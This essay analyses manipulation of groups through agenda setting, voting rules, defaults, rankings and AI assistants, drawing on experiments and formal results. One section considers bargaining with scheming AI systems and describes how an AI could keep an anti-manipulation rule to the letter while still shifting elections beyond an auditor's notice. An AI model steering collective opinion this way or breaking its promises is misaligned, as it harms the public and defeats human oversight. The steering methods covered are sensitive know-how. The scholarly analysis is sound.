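# Manipulation of Groups and Choice Environments Without an Individual Target

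## What it means to steer a group without targeting anyone in it

Collective steering is intentional or systematic influence on a group's decisions, or on the distribution of opinion within it, that does not depend on manipulating any particular member. It can shift a vote, a market or a climate of opinion. Suppose a woman drafts a social network post saying "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." She presses "Improve my post", and a language model returns a livelier version that urges everyone to embrace the technology. She likes it better and publishes it. Nobody lied to her or pressured her, and she read the new text before she posted it. But the same model edits the posts of millions of other people, and if it tilts them all the same way, opinion across the network may drift that way too. The example comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective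 Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), which measured such tilts in several language models and simulated their spread, though not on a live platform. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before withdrawing it.

### Three situations that look alike

Someone who complains that a company or a government "manipulated the public" may have any of these in mind:

(a) The audience is anonymous, but the influencer manipulates each member of it.

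(b) Each message has only a tiny chance of swaying the person who receives it, but the audience is very large.

(c) Nobody's reasoning suffers at all, and the collective outcome changes anyway.

Mass advertising is the standard example of (a), and an easy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, including charm, guilt, exaggeration and stoking a fear. Irving could use the same tactics on a million people whose names he does not know. An advertisement that plays on loneliness, when it works, does something similar to each viewer. Philosophers disagree about how often that happens. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp have argued that advertising which goes beyond accurate information can be manipulative, Robert Arrington that it very seldom is, and Michael Phillips that its critics vastly overestimate its power.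 Their disagreement is largely about how much advertising affects each viewer, and it does not depend on how many people are watching.

Propaganda can also steer a group without targeting anyone in it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, describe it as a sweeping influence that works on anger or fear in large crowds without being tailored to individuals. They hold that personalisation can make manipulation worse but that manipulation doesn't require it. Some theories of manipulation require an intention directed at the victim, but a broadcaster can meet that requirement by intending that whoever is listening give way to fear. An individual-centred account defines manipulation as requiring something to go wrong in one person's reasoning or in how an influencer treats that person. Such an account can therefore cover an anonymous audience by applying to each listener in turn.

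Suppose a million people plan to vote for the candidate who is ahead by 8,000 votes, and a campaign of slanted messages has a 0.5 percent chance of switching any one of them to the rival. The campaign can expect about 5,000 switches, and if the switches are independent, the total will almost certainly be within a couple of hundred of that. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about 10,000 and the rival wins. The campaigner can predict this result with some confidence without being able to predict which voters will switch. No single voter has much to complain about, since she was very unlikely to change her mind and her vote was very unlikely to decide the election. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, a philosophical study of targeted advertising and recommendation systems.

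In situation (c), even the small push is absent. In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 60 want a park on an empty plot and 40 want a car park. The clerk who draws up the ballot lists two designs for the park. The park's supporters split 30–30 between the designs, and the car park wins with 40 votes. Every voter had true information and voted for the option she liked best. If there is a defect, it lies in how the town adds up its votes or in the park supporters' failure to coordinate, and examining each voter's reasoning separately would not reveal it.

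Somebody has to draw up the ballot and every ballot favours something, but that is a poor defence for choosing a particular influence on purpose. Defenders of nudges, the small changes in presentation that make one choice likelier than another, make a similar argument: a cafeteria manager must put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. The entry concedes that the analogy is imperfect, and it is weaker still for groups because Jones has a particular victim, whereas the clerk singled nobody out. The analogy therefore leaves open whom the clerk has wronged, which is the hard part of (c).

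Real cases mix the three. If a woman accepts an edit she might well have made herself, her reasoning is not damaged, but each reader of a feed that has become a little more strident has a small chance of changing their mind. A philosopher who thinks manipulation is hidden influence may still say that the editing tool manipulated the woman, because she did not notice its slant.

### What the influencer can change

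Benn and Lazar start from the idea that what a person does depends on what she believes, what she wants and the options in front of her. This gives two ways to steer a group, through choice architecture and through the information environment. Choice architecture is how options are presented to people, including their order, the default that takes effect if a person does nothing, and which options appear at all. The cafeteria manager uses it, and so did the clerk. The information environment is everything a population sees, along with its order and sources. Search rankings and newsfeeds shape it, and can do so even if every item in them is true.

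In a group, an influencer can also change who listens to whom. Opinion dynamics models describe mathematically how opinions change as people influence one another over a network, and an influencer can use them to plan such changes. *Rewiring the Majority* (2026), for instance, examines how to pull a network's median opinion toward a target by altering a limited number of the links between its members.

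One product may use all of these channels. The post editor offers its version when a user publishes, changes what readers see, and relies on the network to spread the change further. The channel also doesn't determine which of the three situations has arisen. A newsfeed full of lies manipulates its readers one by one, as in (a), while a newsfeed of true stories in a slanted order may influence each reader only very slightly. Knowing the channel helps an investigator decide where to look for evidence, but whether a rule about individuals covers the conduct depends on what happened to those individuals.

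### Claims and structures

Why object to influence that leaves every individual more or less unharmed? Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a social practice. The first, interactional criticism, is about whether dealings between agents breach a claim that some person holds. By a claim they mean a fact about a person that can give other people duties, and they call it self-authenticating when that fact alone is enough to create those duties. In their example of slavery, abolitionists had good practical reasons to win support, but the wrong done to an enslaved person did not depend on how many people agreed with them.

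Structural criticism concerns how the institutions and incentives that arise from many interactions distribute power, knowledge and resources. It also covers cumulative effects that are slight for each person but significant at scale. For example, a customer whom Amazon nudges toward products with its Prime badge may be better off for following the nudge. Although no single purchase wrongs anyone, millions of them together concentrate power in the retail economy and drive competitors out of business.

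Interactional criticism is enough to address mass advertising. It is much less useful in cases of tiny chances, where Benn and Lazar find that the wrong to each individual is not grave, and it has no obvious application to the car park. Their main concern about influence on groups is how power is distributed, because such influence lets a few skilled people exercise power over whole populations.

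They acknowledge that structural criticism has a drawback. In their view, individuals have no self-authenticating claim to one distribution of power or one cumulative outcome over another, so a community has to decide together which it wants. They compare this with a campaign for a cultural group's self-determination, where winning other people over is part of what gives the cause its value. A rule against steering people collectively has to specify a shared good, chosen by somebody with the standing to choose it, whereas a rule against deceiving people can rest on claims they already hold.

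One could object that every citizen has a claim to an equal say, so whoever tilts a vote breaches every voter's claim at once. This seems plausible for elections, and if it is right, some of the hard cases are interactional after all. It is much less plausible for public opinion in general. Nobody has a right that 52 rather than 55 percent of her neighbours favour gun control, but a single party that quietly and deliberately moved the figure from one to the other would seem to exercise the kind of power that Benn and Lazar have in mind.

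### A promise that someone could keep to the letter

The distinction matters to anyone who has to write a rule. Suppose an AI system operates under the rule "The system shall not manipulate any person." An auditor samples its conversations and checks whether the system deceived, pressured or exploited the user in each one. If the system works by slightly changing the probability of each person's choice, she may notice a slight slant in each conversation and correctly judge it trivial for that conversation. If the system has only chosen which options to list, or which people to introduce to one another, she finds nothing. The system has complied with the rule, even though it has changed the result of an election or produced a consensus that would not have formed otherwise.

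A drafter who wants to forbid collective steering has to define it. Adding "or any group" to the term is not enough, because "manipulate" still takes its meaning from cases like Irving and Tonya. On a strict reading, manipulating a group means manipulating its members, which the term already forbade, while a loose reading covers every leaflet and opinion poll.

### The agreement in view

The rule here is a term in an agreement between humans and a far more capable AI system, and the humans can enforce that term only if they can see when the system breaches it. The idea of bargaining with AI systems comes from the field of AI safety. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that deals with the first AIs that secretly pursue their own aims could help prevent more dangerous AIs, built later, from trying to seize power. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon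 Goldstein argue that giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property would make repeated trade with humans possible, though their argument excludes the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans.

According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, what humans could get from a deal with such an AI is mostly evidence that its aims have gone wrong, useful work, and restraint from taking over. Humans can check some of these goods on delivery and others only in retrospect, and the value of the latter depends on how far they can trust the AI. A promise not to steer opinion seems to belong firmly with the goods that are hard to check, because a breach would show, if at all, in the state of a whole population. The taxonomy also notes that a single technology company has no authority to negotiate for humanity, which is awkward for a term meant to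 benefit the public.

AIs and humans both have reasons to doubt each other's promises. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, asks why an AI should believe any offer from a laboratory that controls its training data and everything it reads, since even a signed contract could be a forgery made for a test. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could get all the benefits of keeping promises without anything like a human sense of honour. If so, nothing would make it keep a promise once the other party had done its part and had nothing more to offer.

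Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when a bargain protects humans even if the AI does not care about them. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Let *h* be the share humans need both to be as well off as they were before AI and to keep supplying what the AI needs from them. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep if it gave humans nothing. A division can leave both sides better off than they would be apart only if θ < 1 − *h*. If humans need a quarter of the resources, the AI can have at most three quarters, so it gains from the bargain only if it would produce less than three quarters of its full output alone. Beyond that point, humans can still threaten to impose costs, but Mohseni assumes that any given cost shrinks relative to what the AI can produce as the AI becomes more capable.

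If this is roughly right, a term against collective steering is most useful while humans still have some leverage, and leverage helps only if somebody notices the breach and is willing to act on it. Steering differs here from, say, theft of computing power, because it shifts the opinions of the same public that would have to object.

No agreement of this kind exists. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a subfield of a few dozen people and one small experiment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it did not want to do, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the offer more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish did. Claude 3 Opus was also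 not the stronger party in any sense.

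## Steering through options, defaults and voting rules

The clerk who listed two park designs on the ballot changed the result without changing what any voter wanted. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when such methods succeed. These methods often work even when every voter knows the rules and votes honestly.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

A committee of three must choose one of three options. Ann ranks them A > B > C, Ben B > C > A, and Cara C > A > B. The committee uses the amendment procedure, in which it votes between two options and then between the winner and the third. Suppose everyone votes sincerely, meaning they back the option they prefer in each vote. The majority's preferences then form a cycle even though no member's own preferences do, because A beats B with the votes of Ann and Cara, B beats C with those of Ann and Ben, and C beats A with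 those of Ben and Cara.

Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the winner of the first vote faces the remaining option. A chair who wants A puts B against C first, and B wins but then loses to A. If she wants B, she starts with A against C, and if she wants C, she starts with A against B. She saves her preferred option for the last vote each time, so that it faces the one opponent it can beat. The members vote the same way on each pair regardless of the order.

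The chair can steer the result through the order of votes only when majority preferences form a cycle. If three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations contain a cycle, or one in eighteen. In all the others, one option beats each of its rivals head to head. This option is called the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician, and sincere voters using the amendment procedure will choose it whatever the order. To stop it from winning, the chair would have to keep it off the agenda.

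In the town with the empty plot, the majority preferences formed no cycle. If the park's supporters preferred both designs to a car park, each would have beaten the car park by 60 votes to 40 in a pairwise vote. The clerk's extra option worked only because each voter could mark a single choice. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), a study of how hard it is to compute such strategies, lists adding candidates among the standard ways of controlling an election, along with deleting candidates and adding or deleting voters.

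Voting procedures differ in how much influence they give a chair who sets the order of the options. Under the successive procedure, members consider one option at a time and vote on whether to adopt it or move on to the rest. Suppose two members rank A > B > C, two rank C > B > A, and one ranks B > A > C. B is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by 3 to 2. But if the chair puts B first, it fails because only one member prefers it to both remaining options, and A then beats C by 3 to 2. B wins in any other position. Under the amendment procedure, B would win in any order. This fits a general result that the study takes from earlier work by Duncan Black and Nicholas Miller: if some order makes an option win under the amendment procedure, some order also makes it win under the successive one.

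### Choosing the winner by drawing the map

Fifty voters elect five representatives from five districts of ten. Twenty of them support party X and thirty support party Y. If the mapmaker spreads X's voters evenly, 4-4-4-4-4, X loses every district by 6 to 4 and wins no seats. If she divides them 6-6-6-1-1, X wins three districts by 6 to 4 and loses the other two by 9 to 1, which gives it a majority of the seats with the same 40 percent of the vote.

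The mapmaker can win X at most three seats, because each seat takes six votes and X has only twenty. She also needs to know where each party's supporters live and how reliably they will vote, much as the committee chair needs to know her members' rankings. Both succeed by correctly predicting how people will vote, without having to persuade anyone.

### Heresthetic, and an experiment on agendas

The political scientist William Riker invented the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by restructuring the choice. He took it from a Greek word for choosing and contrasted it with rhetoric, which politicians use to try to change what people want. A politician who uses heresthetic takes those wants as given and changes the alternatives, the order of the votes, or the issue the vote seems to be about. In a passage from *Agenda Formation* (1993) quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*, Riker describes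 a "misty swamp" of things a group might decide, from which politicians "form the set of considered issues." On this view, most of the selection happens before anyone votes.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried to influence a vote in their own flying club by shaping its agenda, as they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to decide what aircraft to own. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting views about those. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and used their chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose the fleet they wanted.

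One meeting is weak evidence, so they then ran laboratory experiments. They paid each committee member an amount that depended on which option the committee chose, so they knew everyone's preferences, and they varied the agenda by which the committees eliminated options. Their model assumed that people don't look far ahead, and that a member choosing between two groups of options picks the one that contains her favourite, the one that doesn't contain her least favourite, or the one that is better on average. Committees with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas, and usually chose the option that the experimenters had designed the agenda to produce.

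Plott and Levine claimed only that such control is possible "within a range of circumstances" whose boundaries nobody yet knew. Their follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), is more explicit about one boundary. The effect is clear when committee members can hardly talk to one another, but members of most real committees talk a good deal.

### What voters can do about it

Ben fares worst when the chair puts B against C first, because he ends up with A, his last choice. He can avoid this by voting in the first round for C instead of his favourite, B. C then goes through and beats A, and Ben gets his second choice. This is called strategic voting, where a voter looks ahead to where each vote leads and compares the final results.

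It helps Ben against that particular agenda. It doesn't remove the chair's power if she expects it, as working out all three orders shows:

| First vote | Held back | Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Winner if everyone votes strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |
| A against B | C | C | B |

A chair who wants A and faces strategic voters therefore starts with A against C. She can still get any result she wants, but she has to know which kind of voter she faces. In a setting with this feature, *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (Eckel and Holt, 1989) found that subjects voted short-sightedly at first and became more strategic with experience. Meeting repeatedly with the same preferences contributed more to this change than public information about the number of voters of each type. A committee that meets every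 month may therefore learn to protect itself, while an electorate facing an unfamiliar ballot probably will not.

In one of Riker's historical cases, the manipulator guessed wrong. Pliny the Younger wanted the Roman senate to acquit the freedmen of a consul who had died in suspicious circumstances. Some senators wanted to banish them and others to execute them. Supporters of acquittal were the largest of the three groups but apparently not a majority, so Pliny argued for a single three-way vote instead of a vote on guilt followed by one on the penalty. He got it, but the senator who had proposed execution then dropped his motion and joined the supporters of banishment, and in Riker's reading banishment won.

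Strategic voting is a more dependable safeguard when a Condorcet winner exists. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, cite Miller's 1977 result that strategic voters will choose the Condorcet winner under any agenda that includes it. But the agenda setter may be able to leave it out, and complicated decisions may have no Condorcet winner.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that strategic voters' power to limit what an agenda setter gets depends on whether she has to fix her agenda in advance. Theorists had for a while thought that strategic voters limited her in either case. In the paper's example, the policy in force is *z*, and the setter's ranking is *w* > *x* > *y* > *z*. The three legislators' rankings are *z* > *w* > *x* > *y*, *x* > *y* > *z* > *w*, and *y* > *z* > *w* > *x*. If the legislators are short-sighted,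 the setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*. Each proposal passes, because two of the three legislators prefer *y* to *z*, two prefer *x* to *y*, and two prefer *w* to *x*. The result is *w*, which all three like less than *z*.

If the legislators look ahead and the setter has to publish her whole list of proposals at the start, the best she can get is *x*. If she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, she gets *w* again. The legislators know that she will keep proposing her favorite of the policies that can pass. Accepting *y* in the first of three rounds eventually leads to *w*, while rejecting it leads to *x*, and two of the three legislators prefer *w* to *x*. They can't keep *z*, because a majority would always accept some later proposal to leave it.

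Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the agenda setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Problems whose options differ along only one or two dimensions usually aren't manipulable, but those with three or more almost always are. The setter therefore has a reason to bundle issues, including ones that everybody thought were settled. She can also make any majority decision manipulable by attaching side payments to the proposals, and three rounds are then enough. A deadline helps her too, because she has much less power in earlier models where negotiation never ends.

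All of this assumes that one person makes every proposal. With an open agenda, other members can make proposals too. In Gersbach and Valkanova's procedure, each round has a new, randomly chosen proposer, and the group votes on her proposal against the previous winner. They assume that the options lie on a line and that each person has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it. The Condorcet winner is then the median voter's ideal point. If that point is 0.5 and a proposer whose own ideal is 0.3 gets 0.3 passed, the next proposer can pass anything between 0.3 and 0.7. The first proposer would therefore rather propose 0.5, which no later proposal can beat. Two rounds are enough to reach the median if the starting policy or the first proposer is not extreme. The proof doesn't extend to decisions with several dimensions, where Ali and colleagues find the agenda setter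 strongest, but sharing the right to propose still looks like a better protection than relying on clever voters.

Punishing the chair afterwards seems to be a weak safeguard against a self-serving agenda. In a laboratory experiment reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs ordered a known series of proposals in their own favour. They went largely unpunished, partly because they returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

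### Arrangements that change what people do

In the voting examples, an arrangement changes the result without changing how people behave, except for those who see through it. Defaults, placement and ballot order, by contrast, change what some people do. These effects are real, but their size is much disputed.

Defaults have the best record of steering choices. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation among new employees rose by about 48 percentage points. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and researchers conventionally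 call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) The effect on final outcomes can be much smaller than the effect on the initial choice. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine company plans and found that, after accounting for job changes and withdrawals, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income.

The order of names on a ballot matters most when voters know little about the candidates. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant (2013), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found that in California city council and school board elections, the candidate listed first won office four to five percentage points more often than she would have if order made no difference. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used California's lottery for ordering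 names in statewide races to measure the effect. In general elections, being listed first significantly helped only minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices, presumably because a party label is enough guidance for most voters. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, it helped everyone.

Estimates of the average effect of nudges differ widely. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, and their corrected version put the average effect at *d* = 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than changes to the information that went with it. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, using methods that adjust for journals' preference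 for positive results. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14, and the evidence for changes to the structure of a choice was inconclusive. Effects also varied a great deal between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero.

*RCTs to Scale*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), analyzes all 126 trials that two of the largest American "nudge units" had run, published or not. The trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up of whatever the government was encouraging by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse. A trial with 400 people in each group will usually detect an effect of nearly nine points but almost always miss one of 1.4. If journals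 mainly publish trials that found an effect, the small trials they publish will be those where the effect was large or chance made it look large.

For everyday nudges such as rewritten letters and reminders, 1.4 percentage points is the most believable estimate because it comes from a complete record. It is probably too low for defaults, which the government trials rarely tested. An effect of this size still matters to someone who wants to move a population. Across a million people, it means 14,000 act differently, more than enough to have decided the election in the earlier example, where the leading candidate had an 8,000-vote lead.

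### Assistants that shorten the list

Shoppers increasingly ask an AI system what to buy before they look at a shop, and its answer becomes the list they choose from. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) isolates this effect in a theoretical model. With or without an AI assistant, a consumer compares two products and chooses between them herself. The assistant changes only which two products she compares. If she instead delegates the selection to an AI agent, she no longer compares products but still decides whether to buy.

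Browsing records suggest that the shortlist influences which products people look at. *Straight to the Product* (2026) tracked the same people from an assistant's answers to the product pages they visited. They visited products from their own answers, not from other people's, and recommending a product affected store visits far more than merely mentioning it. Their shopping otherwise changed little. Some of them may have already been planning to visit those products, which is hard to rule out because the answers were not randomly assigned.

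Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, randomly assigned how the options were arranged. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books picked a title from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would take a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. When the search engine moved sponsored titles up the results, readers took one 22.4 percent of the time, which is not reliably above chance. When the chatbot put sponsored titles first in its row of suggestions but described them neutrally, readers took one 26.8 percent of the time, which is above chance but not significantly different from the search engine figure.

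When the researchers told the chatbot to talk readers into the sponsored titles, the figure rose to 61.2 percent. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance, it was still 55.5 percent, and the drop could be due to chance. Conversation swayed readers far more than order alone, which had little effect here, so a chatbot that both orders and describes the options has much more influence than a supermarket shelf.

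Readers also rarely noticed placement. Salvi and colleagues asked them afterwards whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each reader's score was the share of their guesses that were correct, or zero if they had noticed nothing. The average was 2.9 percent for placement in search, 3.6 percent for placement in the chatbot, and only 17.9 percent even for active persuasion. An investigator who relied on user complaints would therefore receive very few.

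A person may also fail to notice that an option is missing. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for live-event tickets using ordinary filters, a chatbot, or both. Those who had only the chatbot took longer and were less satisfied with the search and with what they found. The difference came from people who were exploring; those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with chat. People who had both tools did about as well as those with filters. The paper attributes the difference to filters showing users what is available, which users of a blank chat box have to work out for themselves. Users who don't know what is available are unlikely to notice what the assistant left out.

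The arrangement of options also affects AI agents that choose on people's behalf. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for consumers. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses they could see, and they tended to accept early offers. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing. But where agents behave like this, whoever decides which offers arrive first can steer many purchases at once.

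### Testing for this kind of steering

An investigator can test whether an arrangement steered a group by holding preferences fixed, changing the arrangement, and seeing whether the outcome changes. With voting rules, she can often do this by collecting everyone's full ranking and repeating the count with another order, ballot or map. The rankings have to include options that the organiser left off, or the recount will miss a Condorcet winner that was excluded. They should come from a confidential survey rather than from the votes, because a voter such as Ben may vote for C to keep A out even though C is not his first choice.

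Measuring the effect of defaults and placement requires an experiment, because nobody can calculate what a person would have chosen on a different form. If the investigator randomly gives half the people a different default or order, the two halves will have the same preferences on average, so any difference in their choices must come from the arrangement. Salvi and colleagues used this method to measure an effect that hardly any of their readers noticed.

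The experiment has to be large. The usual rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² people, where *p* is the share who would act anyway and *d* here is the difference to be detected. If *p* is 17 percent, detecting an effect of 1.4 percentage points takes nearly 12,000 people in each group. An auditor will not detect an effect that small by reading a few hundred conversations, however carefully.

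If the outcome changes, the arrangement made a difference, but the test does not reveal motive, and whether the conduct counts as manipulation depends on the definition. A clerk who lists two park designs because residents sent in two will produce the same figures as a clerk who lists both to split the park vote and help a car park win.

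## Steering through what people are shown

The clerk could also have left the ballot alone and changed what residents read before they voted. Suppose the town's website carries twenty true stories about the empty plot, and she puts the ones about full streets and parking fines at the top. Most residents read two or three stories. They judge those sensibly, but the car park still gains votes it would not have gained with the stories in another order.

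Many websites rank stories by popularity. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that popularity is an attractive measure because nobody can measure the quality of a song or a news story directly, but downloads and followers are easy to count. Ranking by popularity works well if good items become popular early and then get more attention. But an item can also become popular simply because people keep seeing it.

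In an idealised example, two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener copies a randomly chosen earlier download. A song with three of the first four downloads therefore gets the next one with probability three quarters. After many listeners the shares settle down, but any final split is equally likely, so a song is as likely to end up with 90 to 100 percent of the downloads as with 45 to 55 percent. If someone adds one extra download to a song before the first listener arrives, its chance of finishing ahead rises from one half to three quarters. The same download added after the thousandth listener has almost no effect. Real people don't copy each other this blindly, so an experiment is needed to find out how far they behave like this.

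### Eight copies of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a market they could run many times to see whether the same songs would succeed again, which can't be done with real releases. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it.

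The website randomly assigned about a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent condition. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds.

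Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, *G* = Σ|*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / 2*S*, where *S* is the number of songs, *m*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of all downloads, and the sum counts each pair of songs in both directions. It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has all the downloads. With four songs, shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 0.25, and shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give 0.45. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averaged over the songs. For the independent condition, they split the visitors into random halves and compared the songs' shares between them.

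In both runs, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and it was also less predictable. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that the Gini coefficient in the eight worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 with the songs in random order and from 0.45 to 0.56 with the songs sorted by popularity. It was about 0.19 in the second run's independent condition. Sorting also raised unpredictability by about 50 percent, though the increase was just short of statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06). Comparisons between the two runs are also less reliable than comparisons within each, because the layout and the visitors both changed. In the first run 36 percent of visitors were female, compared with 74 percent in the second.

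If quality is measured by a song's share in the independent condition, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent condition, first in one world and 40th in another.

The download counts worked by directing attention. In the sorted version, people had almost a 50 percent chance of listening to the top song and about a 5 percent chance of listening to one in the middle. At least half of them listened to no more than one song. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. People seem to have judged the songs they heard as they normally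 would, which makes this a very clear case of a collective result changing while each person's judgement stays intact.

When Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 mostly older participants, the songs' success was about as unequal as before but seems to have been more predictable. They suspect this was because participants who could see the counts listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier run, so good songs were less likely to be missed. If they are right, an audience that looks further down the list is harder to steer.

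Sorting by popularity made the market more unequal without predictably favouring any song. A song's average rank across the eight worlds was nearly the same in both versions (correlation 0.93). Someone who adds a bestseller list to a website therefore makes the result more arbitrary but doesn't choose the winner. To choose it, she has to alter the list or influence which items get onto it early.

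### Interfering with the count

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran the music market again with 12,207 participants and inverted its popularity ranking. Once the market had produced a ranking, they created two new worlds in which they swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second and second-last, and so on. Another world kept the true counts. After the swap, the website counted new downloads accurately in every world.

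For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually regained their popularity, so the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but some choose what they think is best, and each of their choices gives later people a reason to do the same. The recovery in Music Lab was only partial. Popularity reflected appeal less closely, and people downloaded fewer songs, than when they saw true counts.

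The inverted chart is the most direct evidence here that an operator can push a collective result in a chosen direction, but it gave every participant false figures, which a rule against deceiving individuals already covers. To stay within such a rule, an operator would have to use true information, for example by showing a favoured song to the first few hundred visitors and then publishing an accurate count.

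A much smaller falsehood can also have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a social news website to start with one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. They found that an initial up-vote made later readers 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Comments that started with a down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel these out. In his summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) calls the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends on its starting one.

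The two-song example roughly predicts this effect of an early push upwards, but it includes nothing like the readers who defended a comment that someone had marked down. At least on this site, promoting one view worked better than burying another. The effect of the up-vote also varied by topic, so the 25 percent figure may not apply to other subjects.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

Research on political rankings began with search engines. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, and then looked for more information on a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but in some groups the pages favouring one candidate came first. Epstein and Robertson concluded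 that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, often without the voters noticing the bias.

That percentage is relative to the candidate's earlier support. If 100 of 200 people prefer a candidate before searching and 139 prefer her afterwards, the shift is 39 percent, though her support has risen by 19.5 percentage points. The shift was 39 percent when Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017. Warning people that the results were biased reduced it to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8 percent. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed it completely.

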